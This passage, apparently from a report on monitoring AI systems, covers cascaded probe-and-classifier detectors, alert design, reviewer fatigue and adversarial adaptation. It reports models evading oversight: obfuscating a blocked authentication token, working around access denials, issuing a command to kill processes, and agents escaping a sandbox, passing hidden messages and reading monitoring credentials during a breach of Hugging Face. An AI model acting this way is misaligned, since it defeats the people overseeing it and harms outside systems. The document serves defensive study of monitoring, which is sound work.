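In the final system, the first stage is an activation probe, which adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055, about 8 times less than 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report roughly the same factor. Both cascades used a second stage fine-tuned from the same model, so the saving in compute seems to come from the design of the cascade.

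The factors of 3, 1.8 and 8 multiply to about 43, close to the total reduction of approximately 40 that the paper reports. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers it described in 2025. The older figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing.

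The text classifier doesn't replace the probe's verdict. For escalated conversations, the system combines the two logits:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or a score of 0.33. If the probe gives 6 instead, the combined logit is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. A high probe logit can therefore cause a conversation to be flagged even when the text classifier rates it as harmless. The basic cascade would release the same conversation because its second stage alone makes the final decision.

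Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to extract weapons information. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than a pair of text classifiers of different sizes, even though the second text classifier takes far more compute to run than a probe. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

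The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. Averaging reduces random variation in the scores only to the extent that the two detectors vary independently. If each detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the average has a standard deviation of

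$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The weaker detector in the earlier bell-curve example missed 63% of unsafe cases while flagging 1% of safe ones. Averaging two such detectors would reduce the miss rate to 40% if their correlation were 0.2, but only to 61% if it were 0.9. A second detector that is no better than the first can therefore help a lot if it errs on different cases.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found a similar difference between a simple classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and a neural network that needs a graphics processor. Only 23% of their errors overlapped, which suggests that even a weak, old-fashioned detector can help when combined with another.

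On the test conversations, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and cost a hundredth as much. On live traffic, the cascade escalated 5.5% of cases, which implies that it cost about an eighteenth as much as the Haiku classifier alone. The final system also did best against the people Anthropic paid to attack it.

### What the production flag rates measure

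Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, a drop of 87%.

The two percentages measure different things. The 0.38% is how much the refusal rate rose when the classifiers were added, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic said in 2025 that the increase was not statistically significant, so the old system's true effect on refusals could have been much smaller.

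The paper also gives production refusal rates for all four systems it tested, including Anthropic's own version of the older design.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

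By this comparison, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the older design and about 40% more than the cascade without a probe. The systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things, so even these differences may not be due only to the detectors. The large reduction in cost is much better established than the reduction in refusals.

A flag rate on live traffic can also overstate the false positive rate, because some of the flagged queries may really have been unsafe. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports it as a share of all queries. If 0.02% of queries were attempts to get weapons information and the system flagged them all, only 0.03% of queries would be false alarms.

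The flag rate limits the false positive rate. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so when nearly all traffic is safe, the false positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't limit the miss rate, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss every unsafe case.

### Which cases to escalate

A cascade that escalates only flagged cases cannot catch an unsafe case that the first stage missed. Alternatively, the first stage can use two thresholds. The system then allows cases that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second stage. The second stage can catch unsafe cases with middling scores, but the system blocks high-scoring cases without further review.

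Kramár and colleagues used this design to detect cyberattack requests, with a probe first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either detector alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse because its errors replaced correct verdicts from the probe.

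The second detector helps only where it is more accurate than the first. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that systems should therefore escalate cases where the second detector would improve the verdict, which aren't always those where the first is unsure. They define the value of escalating a case as the probability the second detector gives to the correct label minus the probability the first gives to it.

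In one of their examples, a medical assistant receives a report of a wrist scan, and the correct label is low-stakes. The probe scores the report 0.051 for being high-stakes, while the larger model scores it nearly 1. Replacing the probe's score with the model's would make a correct verdict confidently wrong. Averaging the two would give about 0.53, which is still wrong at a threshold of 0.5, but less confidently. In another example, someone asks how to damage a car. The probe confidently rates this as low-stakes, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to the larger model would not send this one, even though the larger model would have rated it correctly.

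The correct label isn't available at run time, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the value of escalating a case. They compared it with the method from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which collects a batch of cases and escalates the ones where the probe is least certain. With at most 35% of cases escalated, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. Half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so the gain on live traffic, where such cases are rare, could be quite different. Their method also guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the escalated share stays within a chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, and a change in traffic or a determined attacker could easily make that untrue.

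A weak second stage can dismiss correct alerts from the first. *SilentCall* (2026) tested cascades on tool calls from AI agents with a backdoor that made them issue a malicious call. A fast classifier labelled each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. It caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Language models of different sizes then reviewed the flagged calls.

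| Second stage | Calls sent to it | Malicious calls caught | False positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Warning and critical | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Critical only | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| gpt-5-nano | Critical only | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Critical only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest model released two malicious calls that the classifier had caught. Sending warnings to the second stage as well made the cascade slower and raised its false positive rate. This could not improve detection, because the classifier had already marked every malicious call as critical. However, all the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the perfect detection rates are weak evidence about other attacks. If the attacks had been more varied, the classifier might have given some of them only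 a warning, and sending warnings to the second stage might then have been worthwhile.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage instead checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute judges whether the content is harmful. Identifying a topic is easier than recognising an attack, but the first stage also has to send every harmless biology question to the second.

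### Correlating several sensors

Network defenders have combined detectors for decades, usually side by side. One sensor might monitor network traffic while another reads one computer's logs, and a correlation program then groups related alerts. Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, merged alerts that matched closely but not perfectly, with a single setting for how close the match had to be.

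*A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*, by Valeur, Vigna and colleagues (2004), describes a ten-step process that, among other things, merges alerts from different sensors about the same attack, links network alerts to alerts from the affected computer, and ranks the results by likely impact. The verification step, which checks whether an attack could have worked, resembles the second stage of a cascade. For example, the Code Red worm can't infect a Linux machine running the Apache web server, so an alert about such an attempt is correct but needs little attention.

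Verification gets new information by examining the target, whereas auto mode's second pass only rereads the same prompt. Auto mode's newer check of a repository's state is similar to verification. Valeur and colleagues found that each step's usefulness depended heavily on the data. They had to judge by hand whether their program had grouped alerts correctly, because none of their datasets came with a systematic record of the right answers.

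Running detectors side by side takes more computation than a cascade, but it gives every detector a chance to catch each attack. In a cascade, the careful second detector never examines what the first allows. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed that the expected cost of errors for two detectors used together is the same whether the operator decides after each report in turn or waits for both. Putting detectors in sequence therefore doesn't improve decisions by itself, and the advantage of a cascade is that it avoids running the second detector on most cases.

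Their analysis assumes that the two detectors are independent. *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory* notes that independence is hard to confirm for intrusion alerts, since the same or similar signatures trigger many of them. A program that counts two alerts from one signature as independent evidence will be too confident that an attack is under way.

AI developers can make the same mistake when they train several detectors on the same examples. Anthropic's probe and text classifiers use different signals but were trained on largely the same generated conversations. In the tests described above, a larger classifier also supplied the probe's labels. If those conversations leave out a type of attack, both detectors may miss it.

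## Making alerts that reviewers can act on

A reviewer has to decide what to do about each case a detector flags, and a score is rarely enough to go on. Sommer and Paxson gave the example of an anomaly detector that correctly catches an attack on a web server but reports only that the host's traffic "did not match the normal profile". An operator who trusts the detector completely still has to find out what the attacker did, whether the attack worked and which machine needs repair. Better accuracy alone would not close this semantic gap between what the detector reports and what the operator needs to know.

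### One alert, written two ways

In the earlier example, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the team's server. Suppose the agent's pattern matched 14 branches and a detector passed the case to a reviewer. A bare alert might read "Unsafe action, score 0.93". The invented example below shows a more usable report.

| Part of the report | Content |
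|---|---|
| Action | Delete 14 branches on the team's shared server |
| Rule broken | No irreversible deletion of shared work without clear permission |
| Evidence of authorisation | The user wrote "clean up old branches" and did not mention the server |
| Possible damage | Three branches hold a colleague's unmerged work, with no other copy on the server |
| Suggested response | Hold the command and ask the user whether to include remote branches |

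With only the score, the reviewer can approve the command, refuse it or open the transcript, which may run to hundreds of steps. If the score is calibrated, about 93% of cases with that score are unsafe, which is a good reason to open the transcript but doesn't help the reviewer decide what to do next. With the report, the reviewer can ask the user one question, or let the agent delete the 11 harmless branches and keep the other three.

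Software can fill in much of the report without a language model. It can copy the command from the agent's log and the request from the user's message, and query the repository for unmerged work. A model then only has to supply the interpretation, such as whether "old branches" covers remote ones. The report should mark the parts a model wrote, because the reviewer has more reason to doubt them than the parts taken from records.

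Reviewers sometimes need to see more than one command to judge an alert. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, obfuscated them and reassembled them when the program ran. An alert that quoted only the final command would have shown harmless-looking text handling, so a reviewer needs to see the blocked attempt next to the retry.

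A reviewer who has to decide before a command runs needs to know what damage it could do, which is harder to report than it looks. After adding new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. In one of these misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its part of a computing cluster. The command timed out and did nothing. "Low severity" fairly describes what happened, but not obviously what the command could have done.

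### Explaining why the detector flagged a case

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the detector's verdict. Faithful explanations don't always help people judge better, and unfaithful ones can be very persuasive. Most of the studies below come from outside AI safety, so their results may not apply fully to it.

The simplest explanation of an alert is the rule that triggered it. In Snort, naming the rule always gives the true cause of the alert, and an analyst can compare the rule with the traffic. A language-model monitor that follows a written policy generates the citation as part of its output, so something other than the cited rule may have led to the verdict. A developer can check by removing the cited rule from the policy and running the case again. If the monitor still flags the case, the cited rule was at best one of several sufficient reasons.

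An alert can also highlight the passages that contributed most to its score, but some highlighting methods have failed a basic test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. Some of the methods still produced much the same highlights, so those highlights could not have explained what the network had learned. They had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects.

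An activation probe can show where in the text its score rose, but not why. If the probe averages its logits over a window of tokens, reviewers can see exactly how much each token contributed. But the activations at one token also carry information about the text before it, so the highest logit might fall on the last word of "now do it for the real server" even though the dangerous request came two paragraphs earlier.

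A system can also show the reviewer similar past cases and how people decided them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to accept or reject an image classifier's predictions. Highlighting parts of the image helped them no more than showing them the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people shown highlights did worse than the classifier alone.

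Similar past cases should help reviewers judge recurring alerts, such as those raised when an agent repeatedly writes to a storage service the team owns. They might also expose a shortcut like DREBIN's, if a flagged app's nearest neighbours shared only its app market. But unless the detector decides by comparing cases, the neighbours are extra evidence, not an explanation of its verdict. Past cases may also contain other users' private data.

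A monitor's written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but they may leave out what influenced its decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful. Both models are now old and neither was acting as a safety monitor, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current monitors, but any model that writes its own explanations could fail in the same way.

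Reviewers may not notice when an explanation leaves out something important. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and improved their accuracy no more than showing the system's confidence did. In the branch example, a monitor might write, "The user asked to remove old branches, and nobody has changed these for 90 days." The explanation could be true, but a reviewer could easily approve the deletion without learning that the branches were on the shared server.

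One partial remedy is to have the monitor quote the log for each claim and have software confirm that the quotations are real. This catches invented evidence but not omitted evidence. Another is for a developer to test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the stated reason for an alert is that the branches are remote, the monitor should not raise the alert when an otherwise identical record shows local branches. Until a monitor has passed many such tests, alerts should show its explanation below the command, the rule and the user's words.

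### How people handle a stream of alerts

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from security operations centres, where large organisations have analysts work through alerts all day. The practitioners broadly agreed that most so-called false positives are "benign triggers", where the detector correctly recognises an activity that turns out to be legitimate in that organisation. For example, an administrator who scans the company's network for weaknesses sets off the same rule as an intruder. A list of who has permission to scan would help here, but a better scan detector wouldn't.

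*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre received over four years, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks in that time. Most alerts came from failed attempts or benign triggers. At that volume, most alerts never get a person's full attention.

People who approve an AI agent's commands face a smaller version of the same problem. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention when they have a whole piece of work to judge, though people also reject plans for reasons of taste.

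The study of 1,053 paid testers described at the start measured people's attention directly. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was whether they would refuse the one dangerous command planted in each session. They refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 937. Anthropic published the full breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
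|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their help was most needed. The 5% figure is based on only six refusals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

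Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The natural explanation is that after 50 harmless prompts, people expect the next one to be harmless too. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the dangerous command at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the late commands may have gone disproportionately to testers who click through prompts quickly.

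The study has other limits besides its staged setting and the developer's stake in the result. Each tester saw a single planted command that was meant to be obviously dangerous, so the results don't cover the subtler overeager actions that auto mode often misses. Anthropic also didn't publish a false alarm rate for either side of the comparison, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

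The testers were also approving a stream of ordinary commands, with nothing marking the dangerous one as suspicious, rather than reviewing alerts. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to screen everything, but it doesn't measure how well they would judge a few flagged cases with reasons attached. A developer could measure that by planting known unsafe cases in the review queue. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays, which also gives screeners a reason to stay alert.

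### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI gives people far fewer cases to review. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole of each session after it ends, including the agent's private reasoning, tool calls and their results. The model checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity level. Staff then review the cases that look problematic.

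The monitor examines a session within 30 minutes of its end. This doesn't include the time a person takes to reach a decision, and the agent may have done its damage hours before the review. OpenAI says a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for signs of serious misalignment such as a sustained secret plan. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly.

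Some of those investigations led to fixes. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, hiding suspicious content and building a program in small pieces so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. The reviewers found that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged these workarounds. A score alone would have been much less useful for finding that cause. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

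According to IT Brief UK, the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the miss rate, because employees can only report what they notice. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, which is conspicuous in 200 and looks like normal work in 800. The monitor flags all 200 conspicuous cases and 200 of the subtle ones. If employees report 20 cases, all conspicuous, the monitor will have flagged every reported case but missed 600 of the 1,000.

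The number of reports also matters. Even if employees noticed cases at random, 30 reports with no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, by the rule of three. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure misses confidently on open-ended real traffic. Its monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

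### When the alert was right

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and looked for the answers online. To get out of their sandbox, they attacked Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had let them use, and left messages for each other there. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its security tools had raised several alerts.

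| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's tools detected | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents probing many machines on the research network (a port sweep) | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Trouble with Artifactory, which had gone down the night before | Found that someone had administrator-level control, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
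| July 19, 12:03 UTC | Unusual identity-related requests | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The June alert came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. It was correct, and the responders worked out what caused it. Axios reported this missed opportunity in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. An outside review by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, focused mostly on July 7 to 13, so OpenAI's account is the main source for the June decision.

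A plausible explanation is that the alert looked like a benign trigger, since agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe machines. Reviewers needed to know whether anyone had authorised the agents to probe this network, which an alert about a port sweep doesn't show. The authorisation row in the branch example would have prompted them to check.

The responders' findings also failed to reach the leaders in charge of detection and response. The responders had identified the message board on June 27, but on July 5 and 6 those leaders were still unaware of it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were using a new message board the next day. If the July alert had included the June findings, those leaders might have asked why the agents were communicating at all.

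On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By contrast, OpenAI reports that when one of its models used real outside accounts during a test at the UK AI Security Institute on July 28, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute's first clue was only a report of unusual data transfers, so a vague alert can be enough if the people who receive it are willing to stop the work while they investigate.

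OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to serious alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade that begins with activation classifiers on every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

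In the cascade, investigators can assemble evidence from the whole session for reviewers, which a probe alone can't do. But any reasons the investigators write will be their own and may not match what raised the probe's score. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and wrongly paused runs are an additional burden.

The pause rule should help most with alerts like the one in June, where responders knew what the activity was but not whether it mattered. But if they could dismiss an alert as a false positive once they had an explanation ("it's only the hacking test"), the June run would have continued. The rule works only if they have to establish that somebody authorised the activity.

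OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says the model that reviews Codex's risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested. OpenAI based both claims on replaying a known attack and gave no false alarm rate for either. The monitoring described in March covered over 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but OpenAI had not extended such monitoring to all of its research runs, and the incident happened outside it. A page also would not have helped much if staff had responded to it as they did to the one in June.

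For its long-running model, OpenAI lets the user decide whether a flagged session should continue. A monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops, and can pause the session and ask the user to look more closely. The user can resume the session if the monitor was wrong. Users know what they asked for, which security teams often don't, but they also want the task finished and may approve without checking. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which should also help keep users' attention.

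### Which alert to read first

When reviewers can't read every alert, the order of the queue determines which ones they read. Ranking by expected harm, as suggested earlier, requires probabilities that differ usefully between alerts. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that monitors' scores often don't provide such probabilities.

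In one study, researchers collected 510 alerts that three safety monitors had raised on two benchmarks of agent trajectories. In each of the four combinations of benchmark and monitor they tested, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alerts were false. True and false alerts were mixed throughout the score ranking, so no threshold separated them cleanly. This can happen even when a detector separates safe from unsafe cases fairly well overall, because the alerts include only cases that scored high.

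Yan and colleagues built a method that puts the alerts most likely to be false at the front of the queue. It learns from many unlabelled alerts and from 40 trajectories per setting that the monitor had not flagged and people had verified as safe. The method has to find safe trajectories that the monitor flagged by mistake, but its safe examples are all ones the monitor did not flag. A model trained only to tell these examples from the alerts would therefore learn to reproduce the monitor's decisions.

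The method therefore shifts the safe examples towards the monitor's decision boundary, so that they look more like cases the monitor nearly flagged. It also reduces the training penalty for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. Models trained this way from different starting points rank the alerts differently, so the method takes each alert's median rank across several models and trains a final model to reproduce those ranks. Finally, the method adjusts the order using relations between the alerts.

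The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find by reading the first 5%, 10% or 20% of the queue. The figures for the ranking methods are averages over three runs, and those for random ordering are calculated from the 239 false alarms among the 510 alerts.

| Order of the queue | First 27 alerts | First 52 | First 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 13 | About 24 | About 49 |
| The monitor's own score | 12 | 24 | 50 |
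| PULDA, the best earlier method overall | 17 | 31 | 53.3 |
| A small language model rereading each case | 18 | 28 | 50 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 37 | 65 |

The monitors' own scores did no better than chance at finding false alarms. The new method did much better at the very front of the queue, where 84% of the alerts were false, though about four of the first 27 were real. Yan and colleagues therefore warn that a high rank doesn't certify an alert as safe, and their method leaves every alert in force. On a larger set of 4,054 alerts, it found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of the queue, compared with 66 for PULDA, but these were fewer than half of the roughly 200 alerts there.

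Putting false alarms first helps a developer who wants to retrain the monitor or release sessions that it wrongly paused, but it slows the search for real harm. Reviewers who read the first 104 alerts would find about 39 real ones, compared with about 55 in random order. The share of false alerts in the rest of the queue would be only slightly lower, at 43% instead of 47%.

On real traffic, a much larger share of alerts would be false, because unsafe cases are far rarer there than in a benchmark. Suppose half of the benchmark trajectories were unsafe, and the monitors kept the same error rates on traffic where one in 100 is. The ratio of false to true alerts would rise by a factor of 99, from 239:271 to about 87:1. Nearly all of any 27 alerts picked at random would then be false, so a method for finding false ones would add little.

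Reviewers of such a queue need the real alerts first, so they would have to start at the bottom of the ranking. The method ranks a random false alarm above a random real alert about 62% of the time. If its scores followed the bell curves used earlier and its accuracy carried over, reading the lowest-ranked 5% of alerts would find about 11% of the real ones, roughly twice as many as reading 5% at random. Because this gain is modest, possible damage would still have to determine much of the order.

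## Testing against adversaries who adapt

A miss rate measured on past attacks applies to future ones only if attackers keep using the same methods, and many will adapt once a detector starts blocking them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, simulated this with email. Their spam filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages at first, and all 481 after the simulated spammer adapted to it.

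### Who adapts, and how

Users, people who plant instructions for an agent to read, and the monitored model itself may each adapt to get past a detector on an AI system. The table shows the main ways each could do this.

| Who adapts | Evading a fixed detector | Learning from its responses | Corrupting its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Rephrase a request | Try again after each refusal | Send misleading feedback or appeals |
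| Authors of planted instructions | Make the instructions look like ordinary content | Rehearse on their own copy of the agent | Publish misleading text where developers collect examples |
| The monitored model | Takes a harmful step that looks routine | Changes its approach after a block, or after training that penalises flags | Writes or labels examples badly when a developer uses it to produce training data |

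The monitored model can adapt within a single session, as OpenAI's long-running internal model did when it disguised an access token that a scanner had just blocked. A monitored model can also adapt over months, as training changes its behaviour.

Training data is hardest to corrupt when outsiders contribute little of it. Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers on conversations that its own models generate, along with a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor. A developer who retrains a detector on user feedback takes a bigger risk. If every successful appeal becomes an example of safe behaviour, a group of users who win enough undeserved appeals can shift what the detector allows. One precaution is to prevent outsiders from adding to the fixed set of labelled cases used to check each update.

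### Detection as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious cases at a cost. Let $W(x, x')$ be the cost of changing a case $x$ into a version $x'$ that the classifier allows, and let $\Delta U$ be what the adversary gains by getting a case through. The adversary makes the change only if

$$W(x, x') < \Delta U$$

The spam filter added up a score for each word in a message and flagged the message if the total exceeded a threshold. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold, and getting it delivered is worth 20 to the spammer, minus 1 for each change made to it. If the best available changes each remove 2 points, the spammer needs three and still gains 17. If each removed only 0.2 points, the spammer would need 30 changes, which would mean a loss of 10, and would give up. A detector can therefore deter an attack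 without making it impossible, by requiring so many changes that the attack is no longer worthwhile.

The researchers then built a filter that expected this behaviour. For each message $x'$, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the spammer's best response for message $x$. The new filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages, about as many as the original had missed before the spammer responded. False alarms fell from two to none among 2,412 legitimate messages, because spam in its original form had become rare, so messages resembling it were more likely to be harmless. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, the original filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164, so the recovery was only partial. The new filter was also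 given the spammer's exact costs and options, which no real developer knows.

An adversary's response can also change which threshold is best. A later paper with the same title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), gives the example of fraudsters who notice that very large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller ones. In a simplified version, a bank stops every payment at or above a chosen amount, and each false alarm costs it \$5. Fraudsters get ten stolen cards a day and can make one payment with each. Until now, each payment has been for \$1,000.

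| Payments the bank stops | False alarms a day | Daily cost before fraudsters respond | Daily cost after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$900 or more | 20 | \$100 | About \$9,100 |
| \$400 or more | 200 | \$1,000 | About \$5,000 |
| \$200 or more | 1,000 | \$5,000 | About \$7,000 |

All three thresholds stop the \$1,000 payments, so judging by past data, the bank should choose \$900, which causes the fewest false alarms. But fraudsters who learn the threshold will take just under it. The best choice is then \$400, because lowering the threshold to \$200 adds more in false-alarm costs than it saves in fraud losses.

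If a stolen card costs the fraudsters \$450, a \$400 threshold makes fraud unprofitable and they stop. The bank's records would then show 200 false alarms a day and no fraud. Someone who looked only at those records might think the threshold was too strict and raise it, which would bring the fraudsters back.

Attackers who disguise a request to a language model often get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Attackers will probably look for the disguises that reduce answer quality least, so developers shouldn't assume that a successful attack will always produce poor answers.

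Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns repeatedly, and the game never settled. Once the filter had learned to discount the words that spammers were adding, spammers stopped using them. The next filter then stopped discounting those words, so spammers used them again. The simulation was simplified, but a developer who trains only on recent attacks could get caught in the same cycle, so old attacks should stay in the test set. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also runs new automated attacks.

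The 2004 model assumes that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the spam filter did. Keeping a detector's details secret may therefore give little protection if attackers can keep testing it. Activation probes are also linear, but a user can influence their inputs only indirectly, through the text, so the result doesn't show that probes are easy to defeat.

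### Are most attackers indiscriminate?

Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that evasion mattered less than ordinary errors for most networks, because most attackers tried the same attack on many machines and moved on from those where it failed. Studying one site's detector would take them a lot of work and give them access to only that site.

In AI systems, this argument works best for overeager actions. An agent that deletes the wrong branches while trying to help isn't usually trying to get past a classifier, so a good sample of past mistakes gives a fair estimate of how many future ones the classifier will miss. The argument probably also applies to most users whose requests a classifier blocks, since many will rephrase once or twice and then give up.

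Sommer and Paxson's argument works much less well for determined users of a public model. A way past one network's anomaly detector might not work on another network, but a public model uses largely the same classifiers for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people want forbidden information, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to get it. If they work alone, about ten will succeed. If one of the ten publishes the method, all 10,000 can use it until the developer fixes the problem. The other 9,990 can be as indiscriminate as the attackers Sommer and Paxson describe, because someone else has already found the method.

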